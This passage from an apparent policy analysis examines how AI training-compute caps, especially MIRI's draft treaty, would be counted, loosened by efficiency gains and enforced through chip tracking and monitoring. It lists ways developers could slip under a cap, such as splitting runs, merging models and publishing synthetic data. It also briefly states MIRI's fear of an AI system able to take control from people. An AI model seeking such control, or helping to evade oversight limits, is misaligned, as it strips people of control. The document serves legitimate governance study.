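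The two methods can give very different results, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. For an unnamed model with a billion parameters, the Commission estimated 6.5×10^23 FLOP from 370,000 hours of H100 time at an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. For the formula to give the same result, the developer would have had to train the model on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest number given for any other model on the list. More likely, the chips ran at well below 50 per cent utilisation or spent much of their time on something else, such as running a larger model that helped to train the small one.

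An inspector without access to the training code could estimate the computation in a training run from its electricity use. *FLOP around and find out* describes a test of this on two older Nvidia V100 chips, with 88 small jobs that imitated the training of a language model. The experimenter fitted estimators to two-thirds of the jobs and tested them on the rest. A simple formula based on power readings alone had a median error of 12.9 per cent. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips made the formula slightly less accurate, but a small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4 per cent. These results are encouraging for ordinary workloads, but the test did not cover clusters of thousands of chips.

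The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The Forum allows shortcuts in the calculation as long as together they change the total by less than 5 per cent. With a 30 per cent margin, a developer that reported 8×10^23 FLOP under MIRI's cap might have used 1.04×10^24 and broken the law. A ban would have to specify whether the estimate or the top of the margin must stay below the limit. If it were the top of the margin, a developer could report at most about 7.7×10^23 FLOP.

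### Number formats

Computers can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter formats are less exact, but chips process them faster. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its format. The Forum agrees, arguing that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the group's database of models, similarly makes no adjustment when it reports the operations of older models that used whole-number arithmetic.

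Counting operations equally in every number format is simple, and it prevents a developer from getting under a cap by switching to a shorter format. It also creates a mild incentive to use longer formats. A developer close to the cap has few operations left but may have plenty of chip time, so it would choose the longer format wherever the extra precision helped.

Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They don't explain the conversion, but their measure of chip speed is proportional to the number of bits. If the conversion works the same way, a 32-bit operation would count as two operations, while an 8-bit operation would still count as one because its 16-bit equivalent is only half an operation.

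The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple suggested in 2023 that regulators weight each operation by how much its format contributes to the trained model. In his example, an 8-bit multiplication counts as one standard FLOP, a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7, 16-bit as 1.2, 32-bit as 1.3 and 64-bit as 1.33. He called the weights negotiable and wanted to base them on training runs that differed only in number format. If additions had the same weights as multiplications, the 70-billion-parameter run would count as 7.6×10^24 in 16-bit, 6.3×10^24 in 8-bit and 4.4×10^24 in 4-bit. All three are over the 10^24 cap and under the 10^25 threshold. Weighting would matter for runs close to a limit, but a regulator would have to revise the weights whenever researchers learned to train better in formats with fewer bits.

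### What counts as one run

The choice of what to include can change the total much more than the number format does. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and apply their limits to each run separately. The Commission counts cumulatively, starting with the large pretraining run and adding everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, even after release. Under a cumulative cap, once a model had reached the limit, the developer could never train it again, even to correct a fault.

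In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions with clear criteria. They admit that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. They also say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, since training methods change quickly and companies disclose little about them. The counting rules in a treaty meant to last for decades will probably become outdated just as quickly.

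Companies often train someone else's open model further. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model classed as posing systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2.1×10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow only about 240 billion more tokens.

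The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. A relative threshold makes sense for deciding who should write the documentation, but it would be perverse in a ban, because it would permit the most extra training on the largest models. A company could add up to 3.3×10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without being treated as its provider. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

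A long reinforcement-learning phase makes computation harder to count, because the model produces many attempts and may learn from only a few of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while learning from it takes about six. If the model produced ten tokens for each one it learned from, the total would be about 26 operations per parameter for each token learned from, more than four times the six that the standard formula counts. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to capability, and its rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that failed attempts count too.

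These phases can use a lot of computation. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model built on V3, needed about a fifth as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That would be roughly 6×10^23 FLOP, or six times MIRI's post-training limit. When Epoch wrote in 2025, the computation used to train models for reasoning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That growth would have to slow soon after reasoning training took up a large share of a company's chips, but by then it might already use more computation than pretraining.

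MIRI's draft treaty is unclear about how its post-training limit would apply to new models. The commentary says the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the treaty text covers any training after pretraining. A developer might pretrain a new model with 5×10^23 FLOP and then use 2×10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is below the main cap of 10^24 FLOP, so the project would be legal under the commentary, but the reinforcement learning would break the treaty as written.

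### Computation inherited from other models

A developer can also put computation into a model indirectly, by using a larger model to help train it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed predictions of a large "teacher". With synthetic data, the large model writes training text for the small one. Existing rules differ on whether the count should include such methods. Whether the methods weaken the link between training compute and capability is a separate question.

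Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is the teacher of an 8-billion-parameter student, and both process the student's 10 trillion training tokens. The teacher only makes predictions, so running it takes two operations per parameter per token.

| Stage | FLOP | Running total | Who would include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8×10^23 | 4.8×10^23 | Everyone |
| Running the teacher | 1.4×10^24 | 1.9×10^24 | Dalrymple and probably the Commission |
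| Training the teacher | 6.3×10^24 | 8.2×10^24 | Dalrymple |

The Commission expressly excludes the computation used to train the teacher. It doesn't mention the computation used to run the teacher for distillation, but its general rule and its treatment of synthetic data both suggest including it. The Forum's brief doesn't discuss distillation, but its rule that separately trained models count separately suggests that only the student's own training would count. The same project therefore falls below a cap of 10^24 on the narrowest count and reaches eight times the cap on the widest.

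The narrow count would leave a serious gap in an agreement like MIRI's, because large models that predate the agreement would stay in use and could serve as teachers. MIRI's list of approved techniques could close the gap for medium-sized runs if it excluded distillation, but runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Distillation is already common. Epoch points out that Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

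The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer throws away. Epoch estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining the model, though it calls this an extreme case. President Biden's executive order did not count synthetic data.

The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under a ban, however, a developer could publish its synthetic data to exclude the computation used to generate it from its count. The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch considers reward models an important investment and notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited them and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result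 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer close to a cap could move computation from the main model to the reward model.

Dalrymple's proposal would close most of these gaps by counting the whole causal history of a training run. The total would include the computation behind any earlier model that the new one was built on or that generated some of its training data, and so on for those models, back to before September 2021. Under the proposal, a developer would not need to trace this history if every number in the computation started out random or came from data that provably existed before September 2021, joined together in random order. The random order presumably stops a developer from using a powerful model to arrange the data in a helpful sequence, although the model could still choose which old texts to include.

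Applied strictly, the rule would cover far too many models. Much of the text put online since 2023 comes from language models, and the proposal makes no exception for small contributions. If a single article by GPT-4 got into a small model's training data, all of GPT-4's training compute, roughly 2×10^25 FLOP, would count toward the small model's total. Developers would have to rely on old data or prove where every recent document came from. A cap with this rule might forbid an ordinary translation model trained on this year's news. A workable version would have to ignore earlier models whose contribution fell below some minimum, and developers would then dispute how much a given document had contributed.

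### Merged, failed and split runs

Developers can combine trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation and works best when the models share a common ancestor. The Commission counts the computation used to train every model in the merger. Under MIRI's definition, averaging may not be a training run, since it does not optimise anything. Five companies could start from the same base model, trained with 9×10^23 FLOP, each add 9×10^22 FLOP of training, and then average the results. Each run would be below its limit, but the merged model would have taken 1.35×10^24 FLOP to train, even if the base were counted only once. MIRI's inspectors could refuse to approve the runs, but only if they recognised the plan.

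If a developer connects several separately trained models and then trains them together, the Forum counts all of their computation towards one model. If the models are used together but not trained together, as when a separate safety filter checks a chatbot's answers, each has its own total. This is sensible for a safety filter, but it would also allow a company to train ten specialist models just below a cap and sell them as one service that sends each question to the right specialist.

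Failed and exploratory runs usually don't count. The Forum leaves out discarded versions of a model, and the Commission leaves out experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". MIRI's definition is stricter, because it treats a large search for the best training settings as a training run if the search changes parameters. Fifty trials of 3×10^22 FLOP each would total 1.5×10^24 FLOP and could exceed MIRI's cap, but the Commission would probably not count them toward the final model's total. It is unclear whether the Commission's exclusion would still apply if AI systems ran the experiments and applied the results themselves, because its wording refers to humans.

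Splitting a project into several runs is the simplest way around a limit on each run. Eleven rounds of further training at 9.9×10^21 FLOP would together exceed MIRI's post-training limit, yet a developer would not have to report any of them. An inspector might argue that they were one run, but the draft has no rule for adding them up. The Commission's cumulative count addresses this when one developer, or someone acting for it, does all the training. It is weaker when independent companies take turns training the model, because each can stay below the one-third threshold and avoid being treated as the provider.

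A cap could instead apply to the total training that a model's parameters have received, regardless of who did it. Every model would then need a record of its past training that passed with it from one developer to the next. Many open models have no complete record, and a developer that had exceeded the cap would have good reason to omit some of the training.

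## Whether training compute tracks danger

An exact count of FLOP helps a regulator only if the count is a reasonable guide to danger. The case for a compute cap depends on more training compute making models more capable, more capable models being more dangerous, and governments having no better measure to use before training begins. It also depends on models below the cap staying safe as training methods improve, which is the hardest claim to defend.

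In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), that lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these correlations has exceptions, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still recommend it as an initial filter, because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets.

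The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker was more critical the same year. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which can be crude filters if a closer look follows.

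That reply does not support a ban, under which crossing the threshold is enough to prohibit a training run. Heim and Koessler would attach only cheap, provisional requirements to crude measures of risk, and would raise the threshold as the requirements get stricter. MIRI's draft applies the strictest requirement, a ban, at 10^24 FLOP. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put that figure at the bottom of a range where they thought even ordinary regulation would be very cautious.

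### Compute and capability

Among models built with the same methods and data, more compute reliably brings more capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied this with 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best fitted the formula

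score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On the resulting scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65.

They then compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes, so the differences within a generation came mainly from compute. The formula this time was

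C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The scale also predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By that conversion, ten times the compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long. These are averages, and a particular ability can appear suddenly or even get worse for a while as models grow.

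Training compute tracks capability much less closely across models built in different ways. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores substantially higher on a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The same is true of the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scores only 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. GPT-5 also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, but used around a fifth of the training compute. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with roughly 10^26 FLOP. A regulator using the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws might therefore have missed one of the best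 models available at the time.

Compute still matters, since more of it would presumably have made GPT-5 better, but the company that uses the most no longer automatically gets the best model. Post-training is part of the reason. Every model that set a record on the scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because post-training usually took about 1 per cent as much. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero it took about 20 per cent, and their advice now looks out of date.

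### Inference and distillation

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how much compute developers use to run the finished model. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists both among the techniques that can change a model's risks without further training. These techniques can take little compute. For example, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, by a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, would take about 7×10^17 FLOP, or half an hour on one H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed.

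Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. With a gain of that size, a model trained under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would perform on those tests about as well as one trained with 10^25. Inference has limits, since the user pays for it again with every task. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that some improvements made after pretraining work better on larger models, and they doubt that such improvements would let a small model skip several generations.

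Aguirre's limit on the speed of a running system would restrict inference directly, but he set it at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft agreement has no such limit, and Scher and colleagues admit that it relies heavily on capability continuing to come from large training runs. They saw early signs in OpenAI's reasoning models that this was changing.

Distillation is another way to get capability without much training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger language model's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Distillation helps a developer match the best existing model with little compute, but does much less to help anyone surpass it.

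Other developers already catch up with the leaders quickly. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Epoch's newsletter suggests that distillation may have helped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Stopping the largest training runs may delay the next advance, but it does little to keep other developers from matching abilities that leading models already have.

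### From capability to danger

A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and people will rely on it for more important work. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Heim and Koessler add that better models may make fewer mistakes, and they know of no data showing which effect is larger.

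A dangerous biological tool could fall well below any of the proposed caps. Specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structure, need around a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether even that threshold made sense, because researchers know much less about how biological models improve with scale.

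MIRI's main fear is a general-purpose system capable enough to take control from people. Scher and colleagues do not think society could adapt to such a system, partly because attackers could use a new capability before anyone has built defences against it. If they are right, the danger depends mostly on what the system can do and much less on who uses it. Training compute is then a better guide to the risk of losing control than to the risk of misuse.

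Heim and Koessler considered several alternatives to compute besides capability tests, which can only be run after a model is trained. The number of parameters is easy to manipulate, for example with a mixture-of-experts design. "Effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the methods, would account for technical progress. But calculating it requires testing the trained model, and researchers disagree about which test to use. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

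The claim that governments have no better measure than compute before training therefore holds up fairly well. It supports using compute for some purpose, though the best available measure may be too poor to justify a ban. MIRI points out that if a strict agreement really stopped research into methods and data, scaling laws could become a sounder basis for predicting what a larger run would produce.

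### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP can do what would take r^t times as much today. It matches a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP when r^t equals 100, which gives

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

The answer depends on r, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls, which researchers have been trying to estimate for years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to the standard of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019. At that pace, a hundredfold fall takes eight to nine years.

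Language models have improved faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for pretraining had halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. MIRI took from this estimate the threefold annual rate it used to set its cap.

Newer data give higher rates. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that b, their measure of methods and data, had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With k = 0.168, that gives exp(0.297/k), or about sixfold a year. Among the models with the most efficient methods, the rate was ninefold. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only twelve Llama models. The oldest two generations implied four- or fivefold a year, and the newest implied twentyfold.

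The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, identified the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each of several capability levels. He then measured how fast that low fell. The median across levels was a sixteenfold drop per year, and an average using his own subjective weights was about sixtyfold.

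| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | What it covers | Stated range | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with newer data | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | Most capable models when released | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient methods | 3× to 40× | 2.1 |
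| 10× | Epoch AI | Newsletter author's guess for all training | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI | Catch-up, median | None given | 1.7 |
| 20× | MIRI | Catch-up, Scher's overall guess | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |
| 60× | MIRI | Catch-up, weighted average | None given | 1.1 |

At the extremes of these ranges, the cap would never loosen at all or would loosen a hundredfold in under a year.

There are good reasons to doubt the highest rates. Scher's results for single capability levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and noted that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. The critic still thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and offered a forecast that implied a thirteenfold fall in the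 year to September 2026.

A tenfold yearly gain also looks odd over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. The newsletter's author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, collects several lower estimates of three- to fourfold a year, including Amodei's guess of about fourfold.

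Part of the disagreement arises because catch-up and frontier progress are different. Catch-up is how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached with more compute. They can learn from the larger model's outputs and copy published methods, and knowing that the goal is possible encourages them. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

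Under a cap, developers would progress at the catch-up rate until they matched the best models from before the ban. Progress would then slow to the frontier rate, because they would have no stronger model to learn from. If catch-up ran at sixteenfold a year and frontier progress at sixfold, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^26 after 1.7 years. It would need at least another 2.6 years to match what 10^28 FLOP could do with today's methods. The faster rate is therefore more relevant to people who fear the misuse of abilities that leading models already have, and the slower one to MIRI, which fears superintelligence.

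Freezing training compute would slow progress at the frontier by a little under half, according to estimates based on the figures of Ho and colleagues. The best models gain about 0.55 a year on the scale Ho and colleagues use, and better methods alone would provide about 0.3 of that with compute held constant. The estimate is very uncertain, since the gain at constant compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

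### Whether a cap would slow efficiency gains

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so they may not hold once the runs stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. When they trained small models with and without various modern components, those components together made training less than ten times as efficient.

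Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of the rest came from two changes that improve efficiency more in larger runs. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage at once. The other was the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. The two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16.

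If most efficiency gains work like this, developers have been getting more from the same few ideas by using them in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop that. Epoch AI's newsletter calculates from the findings that efficiency improves 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, it would take 5.7 years for training under a cap of 10^24 FLOP to become a hundred times more efficient.

The evidence for this is limited. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP in any experiment, extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger, and did not test better data or post-training. Capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which the newsletter's author attributes mainly to better data. A cap on training compute might not stop that kind of progress.

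A cap would also prevent researchers from testing ideas in very large runs, but under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an idea would only have to work at that scale. Large tests matter today because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, as Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has observed. A limit on the size of each run would not reduce the number of runs. The chips that now perform one run of 10^26 FLOP could perform a hundred at 10^24, and companies would have a strong incentive to use them to look for more efficient methods. A cap on its own might therefore speed up research that makes the cap less effective.

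### Possible repairs and their costs

A regulator could lower the cap each year to keep up with efficiency. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the cap after four years would be 1.2×10^22 if efficiency improved threefold a year, 7.7×10^20 if sixfold and 1.5×10^19 if sixteenfold. A single H100 at 40 per cent of full speed would reach the first of those limits in about a year, the second in three weeks and the third in eleven hours. Scher and colleagues think that only draconian monitoring could keep working for more than a few years under these conditions, since ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

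Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency rises. If society gets better at dealing with AI-assisted hacking, for example, a given level of capability becomes less dangerous. This argument is reasonable for misuse, but it will do little to reassure anyone who shares MIRI's view that people would get no second chance with superintelligence.

MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods to keep efficiency from rising. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the training compute typical of notable models in 2017. Scher and colleagues also fear that someone will find an alternative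 to deep learning, the approach behind all current frontier models, that needs far less compute.

Under the draft, governments would outlaw the most relevant research. The list of approved techniques for medium-sized runs would help enforce this ban, because a new method in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had broken it. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

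They do not welcome the restriction and concede it might have to be fairly broad within AI. It would have to be broader still if better data is as important as the newsletter suggests, because filtering text and writing practice tasks for reinforcement learning are routine work at AI companies, including on existing products. The cap would also depend on the research restriction, which is much harder to enforce. MIRI says that compute tracks capability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted", so if the research restriction failed, the cap would soon be set at the wrong level.

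Governments could instead combine the cap with capability tests. Testing models below the cap might reveal an unexpectedly dangerous one, but only after the developer had trained it. Regulators would also have many more models to examine, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Tests are even less useful for correcting a cap that is too strict. Heim and Koessler want developers to be able to drop precautions once they have shown that a model is safe, but under a ban nobody could train the model to test it.

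*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of models. A company might be covered if it spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on computing. The paper points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics said the bill would cover more and more ordinary models as compute got cheaper, so legislators added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million.

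A spending test would cover perhaps five to ten American companies. It would cover OpenAI whether or not GPT-5 had crossed a particular threshold. The rules could also address matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

The drawback is that small companies would escape the rules. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixteenfold a year, a firm could match last year's best model with about 6 per cent of the compute, and it might spend far too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules for large developers should be. A government that wanted something closer to a ban could limit the total compute that each large company uses for development in a year. This would also cover projects split into several runs and the hundreds of small experiments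 that a cap on single runs allows. But companies can use the same chips to develop new models and to serve customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses.

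## Detecting and stopping a run above the cap

A cap on single runs and a yearly limit on a company's total computation both require someone to check what large clusters of chips are doing. How good the checks must be depends on how quickly a cluster of a given size could exceed the limit.

### How long a breach would take

Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit format, and that training achieves half of that. Then

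time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 5×10^14)

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 2,000 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 231 days | 317 years | Difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
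| 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 116 days | Easy |

The three amounts are MIRI's reporting threshold, MIRI's cap and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues. Their own times are half as long as those in the table because they assume training in the faster 8-bit format.

A low cap is harder to enforce on both small and large clusters. To exceed Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 63,000 chips, and a site of that size is very hard to hide. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP within a year would take only 63 chips, which fit in eight ordinary servers.

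Large clusters can pass a low cap quickly. In theory, 100,000 chips reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. They would probably take longer in practice, because a developer cannot use so many chips efficiently on such a small run, but 10,000 chips would still need only a few days. An inspector who visited every week could easily arrive after the model was finished. With a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP, the same inspector could visit a 100,000-chip site sixteen times before the run passed the cap. Under a low cap, regulators would therefore have to continuously monitor what large sites are running, or make those sites physically unable to train large models.

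### Production and sales records

The outermost check is to count chips as factories make them. The supply chain is unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need.

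Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Coalition members could trade chips with each other under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The coalition could also limit annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

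Production records would show who ought to have the chips but not what the chips compute, and new monitoring would come too late for chips already sold. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for checking training rules through hardware, Shavit (2023) pointed out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips and that governments might be unable to find some of them.

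Scher and colleagues expect past sales records to expose even classified government projects, which will probably have bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1 per cent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, ended up in one place, a training run on them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

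The United States is close to requiring some tracking of chips after export. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose to accept regular audits at the buyer's site as the mechanism. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need not be random or unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them.

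A stricter option is for the chip to report its location, for example by answering a signal from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

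Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026) that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the tracking rules will probably become law. They would be only a small part of what a compute cap needs, because they cover chips sent abroad, and American companies do much of their largest training at home. A chip's location also does not show what it is computing.

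### The 16-chip rule

Under MIRI's rule, a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection between them or work together on a task. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second test, under which a cluster would also need monitoring if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

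Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them under monitoring. It would give the coalition's technical body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, to prevent anyone from writing them off and then secretly repairing them. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

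The deadline looks optimistic. According to an appendix to the draft, governments would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the rest would take up to two years. In that time, a cluster of just under 100 chips could complete three runs of 10^24 FLOP.

One critic argued that the 16-chip limit was far too strict, because 16 chips would need about 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs, and the models from those runs had not caused a catastrophe. The critic suggested allowing enough chips to reach the frontier in 50 years if training methods became ten times as efficient, or about 64 chips. The MIRI team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of cap, because the draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, not 5×10^26. They also recommended assuming 8-bit training,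 which halves the training times.

The reply is correct about the arithmetic. Sixty-four chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year, or six months in an 8-bit format. The critic's allowance for progress is also modest. At sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues for the most capable models, efficiency would improve tenfold in only about fifteen months. But the reply's defense of the 16-chip rule depends on accepting the cap, so anyone who thinks 10^24 FLOP is too low has good reason to reject the rule as well.

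### Power use and satellite images

With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. These methods already exist and do not require the other country's cooperation. Inspectors could then visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that none is really a data centre.

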